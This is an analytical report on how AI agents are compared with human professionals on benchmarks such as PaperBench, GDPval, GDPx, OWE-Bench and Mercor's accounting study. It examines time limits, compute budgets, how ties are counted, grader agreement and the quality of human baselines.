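Some later work has used only the early part of the curve. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) limits agents to one hour on a version of PaperBench that grades only the code, because longer runs had gained so little. The limit saves money when researchers compare agents with each other. But a comparison with people under the same limit would measure the agents at the point most favourable to them, and grading only the code would leave out the requirements that both sides found hardest. On the code-only version, o1 scores 43.4%.

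The plateau after one hour may be specific to o1, a model from December 2024. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model at that date. The strongest models of late 2026 keep improving their results for many hours, so people might overtake them much later than they overtook o1, or not at all.

### Anthropic's two-hour hiring test

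Performance engineers make AI models run faster on the available chips. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes the take-home test he designed to hire them for Anthropic. Applicants get a slow program for a simulated chip and rewrite it to need fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic steps. They may use AI, as they would on the job. More than 1,000 people have completed some version of the test since early 2024.

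Applicants originally had four hours. In May 2025, Hume found that Claude Opus 4 wrote a faster program than almost all of them did in that time. He then made the problem harder by starting it where the model had begun to struggle. He also cut the limit to two hours, because a four-hour test was hard to schedule. The shorter limit probably hurt people more than agents, since applicants typically spend one of the two hours reading and understanding the problem.

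In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the company announced that its new model had "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the two hours. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic got this score by combining several attempts and selecting the best result. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, the model also ran at a high effort setting, with up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) for its reasoning. Hume gives the scores:

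| Attempt | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session, about equal to the best applicant in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computing | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computing | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours with improved software | 1,363 |

In a casual session, Claude tied with the best applicant. It came out ahead, by about 12%, only in the setup with extra computing. Selecting Claude's best attempt is fair in one respect, because the simulator counts the cycles and so shows which program is fastest. The human score is also the best result among everyone who took the test.

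Both sides also had help. In the two-hour session that Hume watched, Claude reached the passing score in under an hour and then stopped because it had concluded, as most applicants do, that the chip's memory speed allowed no further improvement. After Hume told it how few cycles were possible, Claude found a way around the bottleneck and matched the best applicant. That applicant had relied heavily on Claude 4, an older model.

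### Why the best applicant isn't the best expert

Beating every applicant can be a stronger result than beating the average expert, because the best of many people is likely to be very good. But the applicants were job seekers, some of them straight from an undergraduate degree. They included strong engineers, since Anthropic hired most of its current performance engineers with the help of the test, but those engineers took it before they had worked there. Hume later replaced the test, and one of his most capable colleagues has scored higher on the new version than any applicant so far. Hume doesn't say how many of the 1,000 applicants took the two-hour version, which Anthropic used for only several months.

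The time limit matters even more, because a two-hour test measures how quickly someone can understand an unfamiliar problem and find the main improvements. An expert with more time can build tools first. The strongest solutions from people without a time limit included small compilers, programs that do much of the optimizing automatically, and improvements that Hume hadn't thought of. He reports that the fastest human solution is still substantially better than anything Claude has achieved, even with many hours of computing, though he doesn't publish the human score.

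VentureBeat writes that without a time limit, Claude matched the best-ever candidate, which seems to contradict this. But Hume's figures suggest that Claude matched the best score a person had achieved in two hours, not the best anyone had achieved with unlimited time. Anthropic also noted in its announcement that the test leaves out other crucial skills.

The kind of problem also helps decide who wins. Hume first tried to replace the test with a harder optimization problem, which Claude solved once he let it reason for longer. He then switched to puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, and his colleagues did better than the model. Hume thinks Claude's training data included many problems like the optimization problem but few like the puzzles. Because he picked the puzzles to defeat Claude, they show that people can still win on some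 short tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

### Equal hours are not equal budgets

An agent reads and writes much faster than an applicant, and ten copies running in parallel do 20 hours of agent work in the applicant's two hours. The phrase "within the same time limit" is therefore accurate but leaves out most of the resources the agent used.

The comparison changes a lot if people and agents get the same budget. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run of o1 on one paper costs about $400, and they price an expert grader's time at $100 an hour. At that rate, a person's 48 hours would cost $4,800, enough for 12 runs of o1. But picking the best of the 12 would be harder on PaperBench than on Anthropic's test, because agents don't see PaperBench's rubric. The NanoGPT speedrun also matches people and agents on dollars, while TasteVal matches them on compute.

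The agent that scores highest can change depending on whether agents are compared at equal time, tokens or cost. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *OWE-Bench* on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest when given the full time. At equal numbers of tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led at every count its runs reached. At equal cost, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol led on budgets from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt.

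They also measured how much of the benefit of repeated attempts a user could get in practice. Agents on OWE-Bench can test their work on example cases but are scored on hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where this comparison was possible, a random attempt scored 25.8% on average across the models. Choosing the best of eight attempts by their results on the example cases gave 32.2%, and choosing by the hidden scores gave 38.0%. The best-of-eight score based on hidden results therefore showed about twice as much improvement as a user could have obtained.

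### The time limit changes the order of the models

OWE-Bench can't show whether agents beat people, because its scale runs from a starting solution at 0% to an estimate of the best attainable result at 100%. As Cole and colleagues write, the scores "are not percentages of human capability". But the benchmark is a good test of what a time limit does. They ran six models on all 26 tasks at limits from 1/128 of the full time upwards. For a typical eight-hour task, the shortest limit is less than four minutes. These are the average scores of the four strongest models, in percent:

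| Share of the full time limit | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |

Astra leads Fable 5.2 by at least five points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two are about level at a quarter of it, and Fable 5.2 is ten points ahead at the end. The curves for o1 and the researchers also cross, so a short limit can favour one agent over another as well as agents over people.

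None of these four models levels off as o1 did. Doubling the time from half the limit to the full limit added 11 points for Fable 5.2 and almost 6 for Astra. Cole and colleagues attribute the different curves partly to how the models use their time. The two GPT models work until the limit and keep working while commands run in the background. The two Claude models usually stop on their own after about the same share of the time, whatever the limit, but they gain more from each doubling as the limits grow.

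A researcher with a fixed number of agent-hours also has to choose between one long run and several short ones. Cole and colleagues tested this choice in a randomized experiment with Opus 5.5 and Sol on five of the tasks. The agent either made one run with the full time, or made two separate runs with half the time each and submitted the one that did better on the example cases. Each model repeated each arrangement 48 times per task, for a total of 1,440 runs.

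The single long run won by 5.7 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 7.2. A half-length run scored 9.7 points lower on average than a full-length one, and choosing the better of two recovered only 4.0 of those points. Even if the choice had been made using the hidden scores, the two short runs would have finished 3.4 points behind. The long run's lead was largest, at 13 points, on a task in training a language model. On two of the five tasks, the long run and the pair of short runs tied.

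The best way to divide the time into attempts may depend on the model and the task. Cole and colleagues report that on RE-Bench, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts. When Google tested Gemini 3 Pro, it divided its 32 hours per task into 16 two-hour attempts. That division would now understate what the strongest agents can do if the new result also holds for research tasks and for more than two attempts, which nobody has tested. In a test that should give early warning of danger, understating an agent's ability is worse than overstating it.

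A time limit can affect an agent's score even if the agent never reaches it. Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about one hour. On a storm-surge forecasting task, the longer limit added 7.1 points. Other models may not respond this way. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, worked for the same time on the aircraft task and scored the same whether its limit was eight hours or 16. An agent given the same two hours as a human applicant may therefore score lower than it could have in two hours under a longer limit.

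## GDPval: experts choose between an agent's work and a professional's

OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of office and other computer-based work released in September 2025, around asking experts which of two finished pieces of work is better. No instrument measures the quality of a legal brief or a nursing care plan the way a simulator counts a program's clock cycles. Researchers can score such work through these comparisons or with a rubric, as OpenAI did for PaperBench.

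The result is a win rate, and the reported figure for OpenAI's own models rose from 39% in September 2025 to 85% in April 2026. A win rate depends on how ties count and whose work the model was compared with, and it doesn't measure how large the wins and losses are. A high win rate therefore doesn't by itself show that models now outdo most professionals.

### One professional per task

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, OpenAI chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and order clerks. People from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, based on work they had done in their jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished document, spreadsheet,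 video or other product.

The writers had at least four years of experience and 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. The win rates published in 2025 cover a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, that OpenAI calls the gold set.

According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the person who wrote each task also produced the human deliverable. Reviewers checked that someone else in the same occupation could do the task using only the request and files. The writer still knew exactly what they meant by the request, an advantage that neither the model nor a colleague would have.

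GDPval's task writers reported how long each task takes, and reviewers corrected obvious errors. Nobody timed the professionals, whereas METR timed its baseliners. Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 404 minutes for the gold set in their cost analysis and 9.49 hours in their summary of the tasks. The median of five hours is more informative than either, because a few very long tasks raise the mean. A quarter of the gold tasks take less than two and a half hours, and the longest takes 100 hours. Most GDPval tasks therefore fit into a working day.

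### Blind comparison and the treatment of ties

In a blind pairwise comparison, a grader sees two pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them. GDPval's graders were professionals from the same occupation as the task writer. They received the request and the files, and ranked the unlabelled deliverables by how well they met the request. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

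The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. A grader who recognised a model's style could have favoured or penalised its work, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and gave each result to three graders, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. If these were independent, the 95% margin of error around a 50% win rate would be about two percentage points. But all nine comparisons on a task use the same human deliverable, and if that one is poor, the model may win all nine. If the nine always came out the same way, the margin would be almost seven points, and the true margin is somewhere in between.

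Graders could also call a tie. With W wins, T ties and L losses for the model:

win rate = (W + c × T) / (W + T + L)

Here c is the credit for a tie: 1 if ties count as wins, 0.5 if they count as half, and 0 if they count as losses. Suppose a model wins 42 of 100 comparisons, ties 14 and loses 44:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| As losses | 42 / 100 | 42% |
| As half a win | (42 + 7) / 100 | 49% |
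| As wins | (42 + 14) / 100 | 56% |

The professionals won slightly more often, but a company could still announce that its model "matches or beats professionals 56% of the time", because that figure counts ties. By the same measure, the professionals matched or beat the model 58% of the time. Each tie must count as half a win for a score of 50% to mean that both sides won equally often.

OpenAI's headline figure counts ties as wins. On that basis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in September 2025, at 47.6%. The professionals' work won outright in the other 52.4% of comparisons, so Claude was behind however ties are counted. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* left out the ties when it described the figure as "the times when the AI did better than an industry expert". The first version of OpenAI's paper put Claude's result at just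 over half of the tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected this to just under half. The public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

### Why winning half the comparisons isn't enough

An agent can beat two experts out of three and still score below their mean, as in the invented scores at the start of the report. Similarly, an agent could win most GDPval comparisons even if its work is worse on average, because graders record which deliverable is better but not by how much.

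A 50% win rate also doesn't show how the model compares with the rest of the profession. For example, model A might do better than exactly half of all professionals on every task, while model B does better than all of them on half of the tasks and worse than all of them on the rest. If OpenAI picks one professional per task at random, both models win about 50% of the time. Picking two per task would be enough to tell the models apart, because model B would beat both professionals on half of the tasks and model A on only about a quarter. GDPval uses one professional per task, so its data can't distinguish the two models, even though an employer would use them very differently.

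Neither model does better than most professionals across all the tasks. But OpenAI selected GDPval's professionals for strong careers, and they were working on their own tasks. A model that wins half of its comparisons with them would therefore probably win more than half against typical members of their occupations, though GDPval can't show how much more.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later figures are much higher. In *GDPVAL*, Arora (2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The most recent figure against professionals on LLM Reference's *GDPval* page, which tracks benchmark scores, is 84.9% for GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's April 2026 launch material.

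| Model | Date of result | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12.5% |
| o3 | September 2025 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. The first ranking it published had a competitor's model on top, which is some evidence against crude favouritism, but an independent replication with human graders would be stronger evidence.

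If the two latest figures count ties as wins, as the 2025 headline figure did, the professionals won outright in 29.1% of comparisons with GPT-5.2 and 15.1% with GPT-5.5. The professionals would then have won more often than the model only if ties made up more than 41.8% of the comparisons with GPT-5.2, or 69.8% with GPT-5.5. That many ties is unlikely, though ties could change which side won more often when a model's combined share of wins and ties is near 50%.

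Artificial Analysis, an outside company that tests AI models, also uses the tasks. Its version, GDPval-AA, scores models in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. In March 2026, its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* had GPT-5.4 first with 1,667 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second with 1,633. Under the standard Elo formula, a 34-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons, and the two scores' error ranges overlap. The scores only compare models with each other, so they can't be converted into a win rate against professionals.

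In the newest result, which OpenAI reported on 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* gives the gain over the older model but, again, no win rate against people.

The overall averages also don't show large differences between kinds of work. In the first results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons for PowerPoint files and 46% for PDFs, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Part of the gap between file types may come from the occupations, since those that deliver plain text differ from those that deliver slides.

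As in PaperBench, the models did best against people on shorter work, and their win rates fell steadily from a high on tasks of up to two hours as tasks got longer. An average over all 220 tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on the multi-day projects in the set.

Graders also often considered style and layout. Claude was stronger at formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 a long prompt that mostly told it to check its files for visual defects, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients care about broken slides, so it is reasonable for graders to consider appearance, but a higher win rate can come from tidier documents as well as from better professional judgment.

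### How often graders agreed

The claim that GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time is nearly right. Patwardhan and colleagues report 70.8%, but they calculate it with a formula that gives credit for partial agreement:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

H₁ and H₂ are two graders' verdicts on the same piece of work. A verdict is 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the professional's. Their agreement is scored as 1 if the verdicts match, 0.5 if only one grader calls a tie and 0 if they choose opposite sides. Because partial agreement counts towards the 70.8% average, graders gave identical verdicts in at most 70.8% of cases. Choosing at random between the two deliverables would give an average of 50%, so 70.8% is about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

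Disagreement between graders can make a strong model look weaker than it is, because random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. Suppose there are no ties and all disagreement comes from such mistakes. If graders agree 71% of the time, each picks the better deliverable about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of its comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would still win about 18%.

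Graders agreed more about weak models because those models' work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. GPT-4o's win rate, which was below 18%, fits this finding. Some disagreements must also be differences in taste rather than mistakes, since two lawyers can have good reasons to prefer different briefs.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, that compares deliverables using rubrics written by experts. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time by the same formula, only about five points less than they agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and AI models are known to favour their own answers. It also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI doesn't use it in place of experts, and GDPval scores from automated and human graders aren't interchangeable.

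### Severe errors and the cost of checking

GDPval counts a narrow loss and a dangerously wrong diagnosis each as one loss. To find out how bad the losses were, OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used the work but the professional's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a rating for work that would, for example, insult a customer or recommend fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

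GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 2% of all its attempts were losses with catastrophic failures. This figure excludes severe errors in deliverables that won. OpenAI didn't rate the severity of the professionals' errors, so we can't tell from the data which side made catastrophic mistakes more often.

Even a 2% rate of catastrophic failures can matter more than the win rate. Paying a professional to do the average gold task costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. A company that used GPT-5's work unchecked would save almost all of that. But if one attempt in 50 ended in a catastrophe that a professional would have avoided, an average loss of about $18,000 per catastrophe would cancel the savings. In some occupations, such as nursing or financial management, a single error could easily cost more.

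Checking the work reduces this risk but takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch whenever the model's work isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

On average, GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to do a task that takes a professional 404 minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast. But a professional who uses GPT-5 also spends 109 minutes reviewing its work and, because its win rate is 0.39, redoes the task 61% of the time. This brings the average total to about 360 minutes, so the professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without GPT-5.

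By this formula, trying the model saves time when its win rate exceeds (M + R) / H, or about 28%. A model can therefore save time even if it wins far fewer than half of its comparisons. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed professionals down. The estimate assumes that the reviewer catches every unsatisfactory result, and it doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes, a limitation that Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

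### What happens with less context in the prompt

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects that GDPval gives the model every detail it needs in the prompt, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. At work, people have to search emails and old files, or ask a client what the assignment is. OpenAI's researchers concede the point. Graders rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask questions or revise after feedback. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval to go along with practical usefulness, but they don't expect it to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions.

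OpenAI tested how much the context matters by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out, for example, where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out what was missing. OpenAI ran this test on an earlier version of the gold set, so the win rates aren't comparable with the main results.

*Buildrix*, a small benchmark of eight real building-engineering projects, shows a larger effect from clarifying requests. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) kept each engineer's initial request, written as if to a colleague, then had an AI model question the engineer until every requirement was clear. Agents averaged 27 points out of 100 on the initial requests and 75 on the clarified ones, and their success rate rose from 5% to 76%. In the main comparison with people, agents averaged 78 points and the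 engineers 84.

This is good evidence that agents depend on a clear request, but some of the gain arose because the clarified requests also specified the output files and the scoring rubric. Agents that had done sensible engineering in the wrong format could now earn points for it. The engineers' 84 also came from projects they had inside knowledge of. Neither OpenAI nor Jiang and colleagues gave the vague requests to other professionals. People would probably cope better than agents if they could phone the client, but neither experiment measured by how much.

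GDPval's detailed prompts are also defensible, because two deliverables are easier to compare when both sides had the same assignment, and managers often write a brief when they delegate work. But the win rate applies to work that someone has already defined, and doesn't account for the time it takes to define it.

### GDPx: eight-hour tasks without a human baseline

SemiAnalysis published its own benchmark, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, trading, software, finance and law. Agents work in simulated workplaces, usually with an eight-hour limit, and have to find the information they need. Under30CEO describes one finance task in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to search some 2,000 files for the relevant facts.

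Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, gives the scores of the three leading models among the 20 that SemiAnalysis tested:

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |

The score is the average success rate of a single attempt, estimated from three attempts per task, with every field counting equally. All models scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Opus 5.5 therefore scored zero in both and averaged nearly 15% over the other nine fields.

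The models' ranking is less certain than their low scores. SemiAnalysis found that safety filters, which block some requests about dangerous subjects, had lowered Opus 5.5's and Astra's scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Without those three fields, Astra ranks first.

GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval and a newer model's 12% on GDPx measure different things, so the lower score doesn't refute the higher one. On GDPval, a model wins if a grader prefers its work to one professional's, even if both pieces are mediocre. On GDPx, the work has to meet a fixed standard. A professional could also fail to meet that standard, especially after only eight hours with 2,000 unfamiliar files.

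Neither Under30CEO nor Tamindir mentions any people attempting the GDPx tasks. Without a human baseline, 12% is evidence that current agents can't be left alone with this kind of work, but not that experts would do better under the same conditions. The pass mark should also be checked, because the tasks came from 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies and profit when models appear to need more of it. SemiAnalysis could provide a baseline by giving a few professionals in each field the same files and instructions and eight hours.

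## Twelve accountants against Claude: a low average and a wide spread

A human baseline would make GDPx's scores easier to interpret only if the people in it had a fair chance to show what they can do. In October 2026, Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models, reported that twelve licensed accountants had averaged about 37% on four tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the same tasks in all 20 of its attempts. What an employer can conclude from these scores depends on why the accountants scored so low.

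### Four month-end tasks

Mercor called the participants junior accountants, though all were licensed as certified public accountants in the US and they averaged about five and a half years' experience. According to Barton's *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (2026), they worked through four month-end closes, in which an accountant completes a company's books for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results, which Mercor scored against a rubric.

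| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | about 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% every time |
| Time per attempt | mostly 30 to 180 minutes | under 10 minutes |
| Cost per rubric criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Barton's summary of the study doesn't give the participants' pay, their instructions or any time limit.

The accountants cost 49 times as much per criterion as Claude, but part of that gap comes from their lower scores. Mercor priced their time at the median US accountant's wage and counted only the criteria they met, so every criterion they missed raised the cost per criterion. If they had met all of them in the same time, each criterion would have cost about $3.80, or 18 times Claude's cost.

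The low average also makes AI seem to have overtaken accountants earlier. Among the older models that Mercor ran on the same tasks, GPT-4o scored close to zero, o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%, which is still below the best human score of about 90%.

### What the agent's win covers

Claude beat the best participant as well as the average one, which meets the most demanding of the three meanings of "better than experts". A gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, even with so few experts. The 20 perfect attempts are weaker evidence of Claude's reliability, because an agent that fails one attempt in seven would still succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

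The result applies only to simplified tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes the original benchmark, which Mercor simplified for the study. The original has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, with deliberate traps such as files that contradict each other. The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. No model got everything right in all eight attempts on more than 2.6% of the tasks.

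Opus 5 wasn't among those nine models, and newer ones do better. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, with 71.5% on a later set of 100 tasks. That is still well short of the perfect scores in the study. Mercor gave the twelve accountants only the simplified versions, so their results can't show whether accountants or models would do better on the full tasks.

Agents are also less consistent on other accounting work. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than Opus 5, met every criterion in 69% of its attempts at audit tasks, but did so in all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks.

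The accountants' scores are a poor estimate of what a firm would deliver. The participants had no colleagues to ask and had never worked with the company whose books they were closing. At a firm, a more senior accountant would normally check a junior's table before anyone relied on it, and might well catch an overlooked number.

Claude's work would need checking too. Erik Nakamura, finance chief of the publisher Daily Journal, argues in The Daily Upside's *Accounting’s AI Boom Is Widening the Experience Gap* that someone who understands accounting still has to decide whether the output is right. Barton agrees that the study doesn't show that accountants can be replaced, because its tasks tested attention to detail, searching through files and following instructions, but not dealing with clients.

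Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells expert labour and evaluations to AI developers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company hired 30,000 contractors in a year. *Accounting Expert*, a Mercor job advertisement, offers accountants $130 to $160 an hour to write grading criteria and score work for an AI research organization. The startups behind GDPx profit when models look weak, but Mercor can also profit when models look strong. If models have outgrown junior-level tasks, their developers need harder ones, which take more expert time to build.

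Early press coverage mostly repeated Mercor's account. Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants* also misreported the $10.35 per criterion as the cost of completing a whole benchmark. Elon Musk shared the study with the comment "Super Intelligence (fka AI) is now acing accounting tests", according to Amar Ujala's *एआई ने दिखाया कमाल*, but four simplified tasks are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

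### What a 37% average can conceal

An average of about 37% could mean that all twelve accountants scored close to that, or that five scored 80% and seven scored 6%. In the second case, an employer could use a short screening test to find good accountants. The actual scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, which rules out the first case but doesn't explain why some were so low.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | What Barton's summary gives |
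|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Senior accountants score much higher on the same tasks | No results for senior staff |
| Lack of effort | Scores rise when people earn more for doing well | No details of pay |
| Unclear instructions | Many people misread the same request, and do better once they can ask about it | Nobody to ask for help, and no breakdown of errors |
| Unfamiliar tools | Scores rise after practice, or from the first task to the fourth | No results by order of tasks |
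| Strict scoring | Most lost points trace back to one or two slips | A warning that one slip could ruin a score, but no count |

Strict scoring probably explains much of these results. Mercor's experts originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, so the tasks include requirements that are easy to overlook and that affect each other. The full benchmark's criteria give credit only for the final answer, not for the steps that lead to it. If an accountant overlooks a refund that affects seven of the ten graded figures in a table, the score is 30%, even if every later calculation is correct. A grader who gave credit for correct work based on a wrong number might award 90%.

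One of the people who wrote the tasks thought the traps were realistic but that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". The task writers had expected an average of 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. If the participants were junior, they did slightly better than expected, which suggests that the tasks were hard, not that people weren't trying. But five and a half years of experience is a lot for a junior. If the participants count as mid-level, they scored 18 points less than expected, and poor motivation or unfamiliar conditions become more plausible explanations for the low average.

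METR also suspected that its baseliners' incentives had made them look less able than they were. Mercor could test for the same problem by promising half of a new group of accountants a large bonus for accuracy. If the bonus made no difference, lack of effort would be an unlikely explanation for the first group's results.

Claude met every criterion 20 times, so the files and instructions must have contained enough information to do so. This counts against one version of the unclear-instructions explanation, but an accountant could still have misunderstood what Mercor wanted, especially if the wording resembled a benchmark prompt more than a request from a manager.

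None of these causes would reverse the result on the four tasks, because even the highest human score was below Claude's. But they affect how far Claude would lead capable, motivated accountants. If most of the low scores had nothing to do with ability, the best score of about 90% is a better guide than the average to what such accountants can do, and Claude's lead shrinks from 63 points to about ten. The true lead could be somewhat larger, because the best score is partly luck.

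Readers could choose between these explanations more easily if every study described how it recruited, paid and trained its participants, and what errors they made. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that comparisons between people and AI need more rigorous and transparent human baselines, and they offer a checklist for reporting them.

### When baseliners may use AI

Mercor had designed its study to measure how much AI helps accountants. Barton reports only on people working without AI, because models that score 100% alone leave no room to measure an improvement. The accountants' scores could have risen by 63 points, but they could have achieved that by submitting Claude's table without reading it. The full benchmark would be a better test of what accountants can add, because even the best agent misses more than a quarter of its criteria.

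People who work remotely might use AI even if the rules forbid it. The low scores in this study suggest that few did, since anyone who copied a leading model's answers would have scored close to 100%.

Other researchers openly allow AI, as OpenAI did for the people who attempted PaperBench and Anthropic did for its applicants. A person with an agent can usually match the agent by handing in its work. To score higher, they have to improve on it, for example by asking the client a better question or noticing a mistake. The difference between their score and the agent's therefore measures what the person adds.

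Comparing an agent with people who use it doesn't show whether the agent is better than a person working alone. Suppose an agent scores 60% alone and people who use it score 80%. Without the agent, those people might have scored 40%, which is worse than the agent, or 75%, which is better. The baseline is 80% either way. It will also tend to rise as the agents people use get better, so agents could improve every year and still score below it.

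The right baseline depends on what the comparison is for. A firm whose accountants already use AI needs to know what would happen if it removed the accountants, so it should compare the agent alone with people who have agents. Supporting a claim that AI has overtaken human ability requires comparing the agent with people who work without AI.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with people who used the same AI model. The task was to build AI agents for businesses, such as one that checks suppliers' invoices against their contracts. The builder started with a vague request and had to question a language model that played a business user and gave details only when asked. The finished agent then had to handle cases the builder hadn't seen.

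Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared them with the average of three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 alone, which favours the agent if any of its attempts failed. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Task for the finished agent | Two people with Claude Code | Opus 4.8 alone |
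|---|---|---|
| Check invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarize customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Find policy violations in documents | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Make slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Serve airline customers | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions about customer data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Serve bank customers | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

Neither side is consistently ahead. The people average 0.58 and the agent 0.54, but that difference comes almost entirely from the invoice task, where the agent's three attempts varied widely. On the other six tasks, both average 0.51. The better of the two people beat the agent on every task except slides, where both people scored below the agent's average. People with access to an agent can therefore do worse than the agent alone.

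The people's clearest contribution was asking questions. They got 83% of the relevant requirements out of the simulated user, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model. But some of what they seemed to add may have come from Claude Code, which the agent working alone didn't use. When Srivastava and colleagues tested the newer Opus 5 with both kinds of software, it scored 59% with Claude Code and 45% with the software the lone agent used. Those scores are on a stricter measure that takes the worst of three attempts at each case.

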